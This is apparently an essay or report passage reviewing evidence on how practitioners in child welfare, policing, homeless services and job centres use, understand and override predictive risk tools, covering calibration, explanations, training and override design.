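In both counties, a high-scoring child is six times as likely to enter care as a low-scoring one, and the area under the curve is nearly the same, at 0.72 in county A and 0.71 in county B. But every probability the model gives in county B is twice the true figure, even though a supplier could truthfully say that, by these measures, it works as well there as in county A. If county B offered an intensive programme to children with a predicted risk above 20 percent, it would offer it to 200 children whose real risk was 15 percent.

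County B can correct this by halving the predicted risks, which doesn't change the ranking. This adjustment, called recalibration, requires enough local cases to estimate the true rate at each level of the score, and a small county may not have them.

A lower overall placement rate does not prove that the probabilities are wrong. They would still be correct if county B had fewer high-scoring children but 30 percent of them still entered care. The check in the first table therefore compares predictions with outcomes at each score level.

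Recalibration also cannot show why the local rate is lower. Families in county B may be safer, or its judges may be more reluctant to remove children. If the judges are more reluctant, the corrected figure would predict removal accurately but could make the children look safer than they are.

### Douglas County's regional model

Douglas County had a good reason to use data from elsewhere. It is a wealthy suburb of Denver with about 346,000 residents and the lowest poverty rate in Colorado, at 3.7 percent, so it could expect relatively few placements to train a model on. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues used 221,519 records of children on referrals in Douglas and ten other Colorado counties, including Denver (*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, 2019). Placement rates were lower in Douglas than in the rest of the area.

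The developers also set the score's cutoffs for the whole area, so that each score from 1 to 20 covers 5 percent of the area's referrals. Douglas therefore gets more low scores than its neighbours. The advantage is that a 20 stands for the same predicted risk in Douglas as in Denver. If the cutoffs were set for Douglas alone, the 5 percent of its referrals with the highest predicted risk would always score 20, however safe those families were compared with families elsewhere.

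It is less clear whether the predicted risk is accurate for Douglas. The published charts comparing scores with placement rates cover the whole Denver area, and a good match across eleven counties could hide a poor one in a single county. Two figures come from Douglas alone. The county investigated some children with a score of 1, and 0.3 percent of them entered care within two years. It screened out some children with a score of 20, and 27 percent of them were referred again and entered care. The contrast suggests that the score separates high-risk from low-risk children in Douglas, but it cannot confirm the predicted probabilities, because only the first group had been investigated.

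Regional averages can also hide differences between groups. Across the area, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident recorded. For Black children the ratio was 1.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.9. There are too few cases to establish a real difference, but Vaithianathan and colleagues advise telling call screeners that the link between score and severe harm varies between racial groups.

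Local record-keeping also limited the tool. It relies on a state database that matches new referrals with old records overnight, so no score is ready in time for an urgent response. The matching rule also required an exact match on name, date of birth and social security number. If a caller did not know a parent's date of birth, the tool could miss part of the family's history. The developers compared the rule with another matching method on 8,117 people, and the county adopted the improvements they recommended.

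The developers also set up checks for changes in the data after launch. Software tracks a 100-day average for each of the model's 460 inputs and raises an alert if an average stays far outside its original range for 30 days. The checks miss some serious errors. For example, if half the people in the data are men and someone accidentally swaps the codes for men and women, the averages do not change. The county therefore still needs someone who knows when a database has changed and tells the people who maintain the model.

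Calibration cannot supply facts that the model never receives. Douglas County, for example, taught staff in training that the score reflects nothing about the new allegation. An agency can list the missing facts in advance and tell staff to weigh those facts themselves.

### Similar maps in Berlin and Amsterdam

Two agencies can use much the same software in very different ways. In 2021, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam using interviews and policy documents. Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises their findings.

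Berlin's system, KrimPro, divides the city into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres wide, and estimates the risk of burglary in each one every day. A high-risk rating lasts three days. A central unit sends local stations colour-coded maps as PDF files. Local officers had received no training in the system and regarded it as a black box, yet they felt strong pressure to follow it.

Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System also produces a map of places where crime is more likely, but most of the force never sees it. Intelligence specialists choose which crimes to display, add what they know about the area, and use the result in weekly reports and daily briefings for street officers. The force insists that the specialists use the system but, unlike Berlin's, does not monitor whether they do. Most of those interviewed thought it could help them, though a minority of the specialists saw no value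 in it.

Meijer and his co-authors call the Berlin system an "algorithmic cage" because it strengthened existing controls over officers, and the Amsterdam system an "algorithmic colleague" because it supported professional judgment. A separate article, *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021), uses Berlin as its example of an organisation in which algorithms automate professional work.

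The comparison shows that the software did not determine how a police force used it. It does not show how often officers in either city went to the areas marked on the map, or whether burglaries fell as a result. Amsterdam's specialists could adjust their map, while Berlin's local officers received a finished file, and this difference between the products probably mattered too. An agency that wants an arrangement closer to Amsterdam's should decide who receives the output, whether they can change it, and whether a manager will check that they followed it.

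### A needs score in Wisconsin

Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child-welfare services under contract to the state. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. The main tool was Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), a questionnaire with 104 items. Its designers had meant it to structure discussions of a child's needs, but the state had turned it into an algorithm that recommended mental health services, set the level of foster care from 1 to 5, and calculated the state's payments to foster parents.

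CANS covers a child's behaviour over the previous 30 days, so it leaves out much of what caseworkers know. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS could not record a need that staff expected, so they raised the scores in advance. A therapist added that children often behave worse when they start therapy because they are beginning to deal with their trauma, but the algorithm would treat this as deterioration.

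The link to pay distorted the scores further. Staff recalculated the scores every six months, and if a child had improved, the foster parents' pay fell. Good foster homes were scarce, and caseworkers feared that a pay cut would end a placement, so they exaggerated the child's needs. Some foster parents also demanded the rate they had received for a previous child. If CANS recommended a residential centre with no vacancies, staff changed the scores to fit the home they could find. The programme director did not accept that this was gaming, and compared CANS to any other policy, which staff "bend [...] however necessary to make it work for the people".

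Such a case looks like compliance in the agency's records because the placement matches the recommendation. The altered scores also sent some children to therapy they did not need, and any model later trained on these data will reflect the supply of foster homes as much as children's mental health.

The agency had more success with its own tool, called 7ei. Teams score a child's situation in seven areas, such as relationships and the capacity of caregivers, and follow the scores over time. The tool makes no predictions, but if one area gets worse, a clinical supervisor helps the team plan what to do. Staff liked 7ei even though it came with extensive training and extra meetings, which is somewhat at odds with the guide's advice to make tools as frictionless as possible. Practitioners may care more about whether a task helps them with a case than about how much work it takes.

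The evidence that 7ei helped is weaker than the evidence that CANS caused trouble. Saxena and Guha report better outcomes for families, but they rely on observation and staff accounts and have no comparison group. The two tools also do different jobs. The state used CANS scores to set foster parents' pay, while nobody's income depended on a 7ei score. CANS might have caused much less trouble if the state had set pay another way. 7ei also made little difference when a district attorney opposed returning a child to a family that had done everything the agency asked.

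### Overrides as a limited budget

The shortage of foster homes in Wisconsin limited how far caseworkers could act on their own judgment. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this kind of limit mathematically. A caseworker makes a series of decisions and can override the default only a fixed number of times, because places are scarce or managers tolerate only so many exceptions. In each period, two households need a place and only one is available. The default gives it to the more vulnerable household, but the other would sometimes benefit more. The gain from an override is that extra benefit, or zero if the default is already the better choice.

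Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the highest total benefit the caseworker can expect with *n* decisions and *k* overrides left. If she has *n* decisions left, including the current one, she should override when

gain ≥ *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of saving one override for later. She should use the override now only if the present case is worth at least that much.

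Take two decisions and one override. Half of all cases offer no gain, a quarter offer a gain of 2 and a quarter offer 10. If she saves the override, she will use it on whatever gain the last case offers, so waiting is worth

½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3

In the first case, she should therefore override for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. This rule gives an average total gain of 4.75 over the two cases, compared with 4.5 if she overrides in the first case that offers any gain. In the last case, she should override even for a gain of 2, because an unused override has no value afterward.

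Her first decision shows why deference is hard to measure. When she passes up a gain of 2, the records show that she followed the default, although she knew of a better option. She did so to save her override, not because she agreed with the default or trusted it too much.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the overall size of the gains does not affect the override rate under the best policy. If the gains in the example were 20 and 100 instead of 2 and 10, waiting would be worth 30, and the caseworker would make the same choices. The override rate depends on how unequal the gains are. If the larger gain were 4 instead of 10, waiting would be worth only 1.5, and she should override for a gain of 2 straight away. Two offices with equally good staff and the same limit on overrides could therefore have different override rates because one sees more of the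 rare, extreme cases.

The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much an override would gain and how many overrides she has left. Few practitioners know either. The model's more practical lesson is that an agency should find out what limits overrides in each office before comparing override rates between offices.

### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues analysed records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014 to see whether real decisions resemble the model. Caseworkers used their professional judgment, without a scoring tool, to place households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. The researchers reconstructed a baseline rule by fitting a small decision tree to 34 household characteristics, then counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. The caseworkers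 never saw this rule, so the data cannot show how people respond to an algorithm's advice.

Caseworkers tended to override the tree in favour of the type of housing where vacancies had opened up. After a week in which 4.4 more households left transitional housing (a difference of one standard deviation), the odds that a caseworker would choose shelter for a household that the tree had assigned to transitional housing were 19 percent lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10 percent higher, although that estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. More departures from shelters went with more overrides towards shelter.

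This fits the idea that caseworkers ration their overrides, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The tree's recommendations did not account for how many places were free. If it recommended transitional housing and none was available, a caseworker had to send the household to shelter whatever she thought, and the researchers would have counted that as an override. They argue that the pattern does not merely reflect availability, because they adjusted for the tree's recommendation. But even with that adjustment, a caseworker could not follow a recommendation for housing that was full. The researchers also accept that the result does not distinguish their model from the general idea that discretion responds to scarcity.

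The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most other months. The model predicts this early use of overrides when gains are fairly similar from case to case. But households with more complicated problems may also wait over the weekend for a Monday decision, and the data fit both explanations.

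### Unequal treatment between places

If a household's chance of transitional housing depends on how many others moved out last week, two households in the same situation will be treated differently. The same can happen between counties, offices or individual workers, which is a serious objection to fitting tools and decisions to local conditions. Munro cites several studies in which professionals often disagreed about what counts as maltreatment and which cases were serious enough to investigate. More room for local judgment may simply allow more such disagreement.

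Local calibration can add to the problem. If one county's courts remove children more readily than another's, a model recalibrated to each county will give a family in the stricter county a higher risk score than a family with an identical history in the other. If staff respond to the higher scores by investigating more families, the software helps preserve the difference between the counties.

A uniform rule does not guarantee equal treatment either. In the two-county example, a single cutoff of 20 percent would have given the intensive programme to children in county B whose real risk was half that of the children who qualified in county A. A uniform rule also would not make up for a lack of vacancies in St. Louis or foster homes in Wisconsin. It is better to standardise what can be the same everywhere and review the rest. Douglas County, for example, used region-wide score cutoffs and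 planned for two senior managers to review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to close. It also planned periodic reviews of low-scoring referrals that teams had investigated.

Such a review finds only decisions that conflict with a very high or very low score, so two offices could treat families with middling scores quite differently without anyone noticing. To check for this, an agency could give several offices the same past referrals and compare their decisions. If the offices decide identical files differently, the cause lies with the staff or their instructions, and training or clearer rules may help. If they agree on the files but treat real families differently because one office has no services to offer, the agency has to pay for more services or accept the inequality.

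## Helping practitioners understand a tool

Training can make two offices' decisions more alike only if it teaches staff what the score means. In Nesta's guide, Snow expects staff who understand a tool both to trust it and to be cautious about its limits.

"Understanding" can mean knowing five different things about a tool. Each can give a child-protection worker a good reason to depart from a score:

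| What the worker knows | A good reason to depart from the score |
|---|---|
| What the tool predicts | It predicts removal within two years, but the worker has to decide whether the child is safe now |
| Which data it uses, and how old they are | It counts the father's record, but he is in jail and has no contact with the child |
| What it leaves out | A dangerous relative is staying with the family, and the tool has no record of the visit |
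| How often it errs | Most children with this score stay at home, and the new allegation is minor |
| Why this child got this score | The score is high mainly because two parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other |

A worker needs to know what the tool predicts, what data it uses and what it leaves out, because a good reason to depart from its score is usually a fact that the tool lacks or has wrong. Suppose she hears about a dangerous relative. She should treat the risk as higher than the score if the tool has no record of him, but if the score already accounts for him, she would be counting the same danger twice. The tool's error rate helps her judge how strong her contrary evidence has to be. She can often manage without an explanation of the individual score, because she can compare the list of inputs with the family's file. With hundreds of inputs that takes time, and an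 explanation could direct her to the record worth checking.

### Why 15 out of 20 is not 75 percent

In the Colorado county that *Better Together?* studied, teams saw a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the predicted chance of removal within two years in a corner of the screen.

| Score | Predicted chance of removal | Expected to stay at home, out of 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% | More than 99 |
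| 15 | 14% | 86 |
| 20 | 48% | 52 |

A worker who reads a score of 15 out of 20 like an exam mark might put the risk at 75 percent, more than five times the tool's prediction. Even a child who scores 20 is slightly more likely to stay at home than not.

The score gives this impression because it is a rank, with an equal share of children at each of the 20 levels. A child with a 15 ranks above about 70 percent of the others but can still be unlikely to enter care, because removal is rare. Risk also rises faster near the top of the scale. Each point adds about one percentage point of risk on average between 1 and 15, and almost seven between 15 and 20. A child with a 15 therefore has less than a third of the risk of a child with a 20.

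The percentage can also mislead a team that sees nothing else. A risk of 14 percent may sound low even though it is at least 28 times the risk at a score of 1, a difference that matters to a team that can investigate only some families. The risk that a score stands for also varies by place. In Douglas County, a score of 20 stood for a risk of 35 percent.

Workers in the trial county knew that risk rises unevenly along the scale, yet in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the score. Douglas County's teams also had percentages on the screen and still found middle scores uninformative. An agency that wants staff to use the percentage should probably make it the main figure, for example "14 in 100", and show the rank beside it. A general accuracy figure can't replace the percentage. A worker can't tell from the Colorado model's area under the curve, which was 0.76, what usually happens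 to children with a score of 15.

The county taught its staff what the score left out. One training example was a child with no history in the system and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate however low the score. Another was a child with a long history, and so probably a high score, whose new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Staff knew what data the tool used and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child had scored high or low. Children still did better when teams had access to the tool, so a score can apparently help even without an explanation for each case. But the trial did not vary what staff knew, so it cannot show how much the training contributed.

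### How Allegheny's staff worked out the model

Allegheny County published detailed documents about its tool but told staff very little about how it worked. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff remembered learning how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall being told which factors it used or how much each one counted. The county deliberately withheld this information because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

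So staff worked it out for themselves. They would informally "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before opening it, and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some left a relative out of the calculation, ran the score, put the relative back and ran it again. They concluded, correctly, that a history of many referrals tends to raise the score. Other beliefs were wrong or only partly right:

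| What some staff believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| More people on a report mean a higher score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised the score, but more children lowered it |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | The model had not used welfare records since November 2018 |
| The new allegation makes no difference | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

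The mistake about public assistance could easily lead to a bad override. A supervisor who wrongly thinks a family scored high because it receives benefits has a seemingly principled reason to discount the score, even though the score may be based on something that matters.

Staff tried to influence the score despite the secrecy. One participant, who correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, held back when entering allegations that might raise it unfairly. The secrecy also made the tool look erratic. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and a screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

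Staff had better reasons for their decisions when they relied on what they knew about the family. In one case, workers overrode a high score because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. These cases support the earlier suggestion, from the study of Allegheny's software fault, that screeners compensated for wrong scores by checking them against other information.

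The deepest disagreement was about what the model should predict. Staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted what might happen over two years. The designers had chosen the longer period to complement the staff's short-term view. Some workers thought the prediction should not affect their decision. Others were open to it but did not know how to combine it with an allegation about the previous night. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager with a high score whose only reported problem was truancy. A screener objected that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children."

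In 2018 a county official attributed the staff's focus on the immediate allegation to a lack of trust in the score. Distrust was probably part of the reason, but a worker who thinks the model was designed to predict the wrong thing will not change her mind because someone explains how it calculates the score.

Some workers said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgment to avoid trouble. An analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff overrode high scores. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, then changed one from screening out to screening in while a researcher watched. The researchers saw screeners use the tool for only seven recommendations and two supervisors use it for 14 decisions, so the study is much better evidence of what staff believed than of how often their beliefs affected a family.

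### Dutch officials who got a flag and no reason

The Dutch tax authority gave its officials even less explanation. From 2013, it used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and an official checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official received no information about why the model had flagged an application.

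An official in this position knows that something may be wrong but not what. She cannot check the specific fact behind the suspicion, so to clear the family she has to go through the whole file and find nothing wrong. If she finds a missing signature, she may take it for the problem the model detected, even if it had nothing to do with the score. She also cannot object to the use of nationality if she does not know that it affected the score.

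Showing officials on screen why a parent was suspected would have given some of them something to challenge, but it would not have been enough to prevent the scandal. Other officials might have accepted nationality as a sensible ground for suspicion, and the authority also demanded full repayment from parents over small errors, regardless of why those parents had first come under scrutiny.

### Reasons on the screen in Portuguese job centres

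Portugal's employment service uses a tool to predict whether a jobseeker will be out of work for a year or more. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how the tool rates people as low, medium or high risk, and counsellors then choose help such as retraining or job-search courses. From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers tested a new model at six job centres. All counsellors saw the rating and the underlying probability. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres also saw the six factors that contributed most to the rating, while the 77 at the other three did not. Each counsellor kept or replaced the rating, then scored their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

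The researchers chose the six factors with a method called SHAP, which takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and assigns a share of it to each of the model's inputs. For example, a model might have two inputs, age and whether the person receives a subsidy, and an average predicted risk of 20 percent. For a certain man, adding only his age raises the prediction to 40 percent, adding only his subsidy raises it to 30 percent, and adding both raises it to 60 percent. Age adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 25. The subsidy adds 10 or 20 points, so SHAP assigns it 15, and the two shares add up to the full 40-point difference.

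These numbers are easy to misread. They describe the model, not the labour market, so "university degree: raises risk" does not mean that a degree keeps people out of work. When inputs overlap, the importance assigned to them is also split between them. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović point out in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) that a protected characteristic can therefore rank lower when the model includes other inputs that depend on it. A list of six factors might have left out nationality even in a model like the Dutch one.

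On average, the explanations slightly increased counsellors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions, according to *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021).

Showing the explanation raised counsellors' confidence more when it listed factors they already treated as important. Wan and colleagues first estimated which factors these were, such as age and receiving a subsidy. They then compared cases where at least four of the displayed factors were on that list with cases where none were. The explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the cases with the larger overlap. However, an explanation's agreement with counsellors' existing views is not evidence that the prediction was right.

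*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) looked at reasons that clashed with counsellors' beliefs. One was a college education, which the model tended to associate with a higher risk of long unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the risk ratings of graduates. The study examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk. When college education was not among the top factors, final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate at the centres with explanations than at the others. When it was, the gap grew by another 10 points. The researchers theorise that the disputed factor drew counsellors' attention away from everything else about the person.

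That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of cases suggests. The researchers randomised six job centres, not individual counsellors, so graduates at three of the centres may have had different prospects. For these cases, the researchers estimated a gap of about 19 points where counsellors changed the rating and about 7 points where they kept it, though the second estimate is imprecise. A rating that nobody changed is exactly as accurate as the model, so a distracted counsellor cannot have made it worse. The 7-point gap would therefore mean either that the explanations affected which ratings counsellors kept or that the centres differed.

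The pandemic also began partway through the test. It probably made long spells of unemployment more common, and so made counsellors who had lowered a rating look worse than in an ordinary year.

The finding is still awkward for designers, because practitioners most want a reason when they disagree with the tool. MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* describes research with child-welfare screeners, who were less interested in how the model worked than in why its prediction differed from their intuition. Even a simple model confused them if its factors had unclear names. Plain wording can fix the names, but it may not stop a counsellor from arguing with the one factor she disagrees with and overlooking the other five.

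Other experiments suggest a different danger, that explanations make bad advice more persuasive. In online experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the 2025 experiment with retired police officers, explanations raised trust in a biased system without improving decisions. The survey of serving Dutch officers found no clear effect on trust. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* seems right to argue that methods for explaining models have not been shown to be useful in the real world.

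This evidence supports only part of Snow's claim. Explanations sometimes raise trust, but in these experiments they did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Allegheny's staff were cautious without understanding the tool, and their mistaken beliefs could make them cautious about the wrong scores. Supporting the full claim would require evidence that people who know more about a tool are better at choosing when to override it, which Snow's interviews could not provide.

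### Training, data menus and feedback

The guide's three checklist items on understanding are "show me the data", "demonstrate value" and "feedback loops". All three rely partly on training or briefings, and the evidence on training is discouraging. Snow found that people with the same training on the same tool differed enormously in what they knew, and some Douglas County staff misunderstood their tool's inputs after a three-hour course. In *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023), practitioners at two county agencies also described limited understanding as one of the barriers.

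The content of the training may be part of the problem. To show a tool's value, the guide suggests telling staff about people the tool identified who then got help. It also suggests giving staff ten minutes to summarise 30 pages about one person, and comparing the tool to a supermarket till, which adds up purchases faster than a clerk. These methods may well make staff keener to use a tool, but they would work equally well for a bad one. The till is a particularly poor comparison because a sum has a right answer that anyone can check.

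A better exercise would mix past cases in which the tool was badly wrong with cases in which staff were badly wrong. Trainees could say which scores they would depart from and why, then learn what happened. The guide makes a similar suggestion under agency, to discuss scenarios in which the tool and the practitioner disagree, but without outcomes. Wan and colleagues also recommend teaching the model's general principles and shortcomings, and showing staff real cases with their results. These approaches have had little testing. At the least, an agency can ask staff a few questions after the course, such as whether the tool uses the new allegation and what a score of 15 means, instead of only recording who attended.

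The guide proposes a drop-down menu that shows staff the agencies and types of record behind a score, with the date of the last update. Allegheny's supervisor could have learned from it that welfare records no longer counted towards the score. The menu need not show how much each input counts, so it should add little to the risk of gaming.

Someone has to keep a tool's documentation accurate. Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues, in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, compared the documentation of a Danish job-placement model with its code and found that the two differed. They also found that the model relied on the jobseeker's own estimate of how long unemployment would last. A counsellor who did not know this might hear a pessimistic estimate, see a high risk score and treat them as two independent warnings.

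The menu should also list the inputs the model uses. The trial county in Colorado published all the inputs the developers had considered but, under an agreement with them, did not disclose which ones the final model kept. A worker could therefore assume that the score reflected an input that the final model didn't use.

For feedback, the guide recommends presenting evaluations of the tool's accuracy to staff in person and inviting its designers to visit once or twice a year. Staff need some source of this information. The Los Angeles caseworkers' guesses about their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, and the Portuguese counsellors never learned how accurate their own assessments were. Allegheny's tool had a comment field, but workers told Kawakami and colleagues that the replies mostly explained why the score had been right, and some workers stopped commenting.

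To help the Portuguese counsellors check whether they were right about graduates, a report could have shown how many of the graduates whose rating they had lowered were still out of work a year later. An average accuracy rate would not have given them this information. A job centre can produce such a report fairly easily because it learns the outcome for nearly everyone, although the help it gives also affects that outcome. A child-protection agency would find this harder because it may hear nothing more about a family after closing a referral.

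The report should show both the tool's errors and the staff's. Snow warns that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than their own, so listing only the tool's errors could discourage staff from using a tool that errs less often than they do. Listing only the staff's errors would repeat what Allegheny's workers disliked about the replies to their comments.

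## Preserving practitioners' freedom to judge

A worker who knows why a score is wrong also needs the freedom to depart from it. Nesta's guide covers this under agency, its third principle. The four checklist items for this principle are co-design, letting staff adapt how they use the tool, supporting them in hard cases, and discouraging deference "but not too much".

"Agency" can mean the formal right to override a tool, the practical ability to do so, influence over the tool's design, or a say in whether to use a tool at all. Staff may have some of these without the others. A supervisor in Allegheny County has the formal right to close a high-scoring referral, but her practical ability is weaker because she has to justify the override and knows that an analytics team is watching the override rate. She and her colleagues have had some influence over the tool's design. According to Kawakami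 and colleagues, the county added broad categories of allegation to the model in 2018 because workers wanted it to take the allegation into account. Managers and politicians usually decide whether to use a tool at all, although Kawakami and colleagues note that several American child-welfare tools failed after social workers or affected communities raised concerns. The guide hardly discusses this last kind of agency.

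Several design choices affect how much agency staff have. Their likely effects differ, and the evidence for some is thin:

| Design choice | Deference | Aversion | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff record a judgment before seeing the score | Falls | May rise | Little, in the one experiment below that timed it |
| A threshold sets the default decision | Rises for flagged cases | May rise if staff resent it | Falls on those who depart |
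| Staff give reasons for departures only | May rise | Less visible, but not necessarily lower | Falls on those who depart |
| Staff give reasons for every decision | Probably falls | Unclear | High |
| A peer or supervisor reviews disagreements | May rise if staff avoid review | May fall | Grows with the number of disagreements |
| Staff can send feedback | Depends on the response | Falls if the agency acts on it | Small for each comment |
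| Staff help to design the tool | Unclear | Probably falls | Mostly before launch |

### Judging before or after the score appears

The guide lets practitioners decide when to consult the tool. Some wanted to form a view first, while others used it from the start. But the timing affects how much influence the score has.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI tool's estimates to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the estimates together with each image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

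The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI's differed, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. They also found the AI's advice less useful. Committing first did not lengthen the task.

Seeing the AI's estimates from the start helped the radiologists only marginally. The AI was more accurate than they were, so it could have helped a great deal, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, it made very little difference whether they saw the estimates from the start. That is mildly encouraging for child protection, but a study of 19 radiologists assessing dogs is a weak basis for predicting what social workers will do.

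Fogliato and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments with lay people. Committing first led to slightly better predictions in one and less reliance on wrong advice in another, but made no detectable difference in the third. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judging simulated legal cases were more accurate if they gave their verdicts before seeing incorrect AI support. Seeing correct support first appeared to help in one experiment, but the benefit was not statistically significant in a second, larger one. If that pattern holds, committing first protects people from bad advice while losing little of the benefit of good advice, though the non-significant result does not show that nothing is lost.

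People's confidence in their first answer may help explain the effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI system. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence seems to have made people resist good advice as well as bad.

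An agency therefore needs to know whether its staff or the tool are right more often when they disagree. Suppose a worker's own answer would differ from the tool's in 100 yes-or-no cases. She chooses the tool's answer in 50 percent of them if she sees it first, and in 20 percent if she commits to her own answer first, whichever answer is right.

| | Correct if she sees the score first | Correct if she commits first |
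|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 60 of the 100 | 50 | 44 |
| Tool right in 40 of the 100 | 50 | 56 |

An agency can also find out which row it is in by recording first judgments. It could require them in all cases for a few months, examine the disagreements where it later learns the outcome, and then choose the order.

### Letting people change a forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that control reduces algorithm aversion. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

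Only 32 percent of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

In a second experiment with 816 people, participants were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust it, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. Of those who could not change the model, 47 percent chose it, compared with 71 percent of those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with up to 5, and 68 percent with up to 2.

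In a third experiment, people made a second round of forecasts after using a method and learning how well they had done. Those who chose to adjust the model within a 10-percentile limit were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who left the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely, and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Participants chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But people who were offered the limited option also did better overall than those who were offered the unlimited one.

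In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74 percent chose the model, compared with 51 percent when they could not change it. Showing participants how the model worked made no significant difference (64 percent against 60), although the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Some control over the model seems to reduce aversion more than an explanation does.

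Snow cites Dietvorst and colleagues' work to explain why practitioners who could adjust a tool tolerated its flaws. The work supports her claim about aversion to algorithms, but it is much weaker evidence on whether agency improves judgment. The participants had no information that the model lacked, so they had little to add. Bohlen's participants were off by 100 bicycles on average even when they could adjust the forecasts freely, while the model was off by about 80. A social worker who knows that a dangerous relative is visiting has a much better reason to change a score, and a limit of two points would stop her from changing it enough. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

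If people accept a model because they can move its predictions by two percentiles, as in the second experiment, an agency can reduce aversion by offering control that changes almost nothing. Staff might be happier with the tool, but families would not get better decisions. An agency that wants practitioners to correct errors has to let them make changes large enough to alter the outcome.

### Thresholds, reasons and reviews

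A mandatory threshold, like Allegheny's screen-in flag, makes it harder for staff to depart from a model's recommendation than an advisory score does. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment suggests that limiting such departures can improve accuracy when people have no information beyond what the model uses. Child protection staff often do have more information, so a mandatory threshold needs an override that they are willing to use.

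In Allegheny, workers who override a high-risk flag have to write an explanation. The tool's designers meant this step to make people stop and think. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that the step was tedious, and the researchers suggest that some may agree with the flag to avoid it. The rule also leaves the agency with no record of why workers agreed, even when they did so against their own judgment.

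Asking for a reason in every case would remove the incentive to agree with the tool, but it would take more time. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a month, departs from the tool in 150 of them, and needs three minutes to write each reason. Explaining every decision would take 50 hours a month, compared with seven and a half hours for the departures alone.

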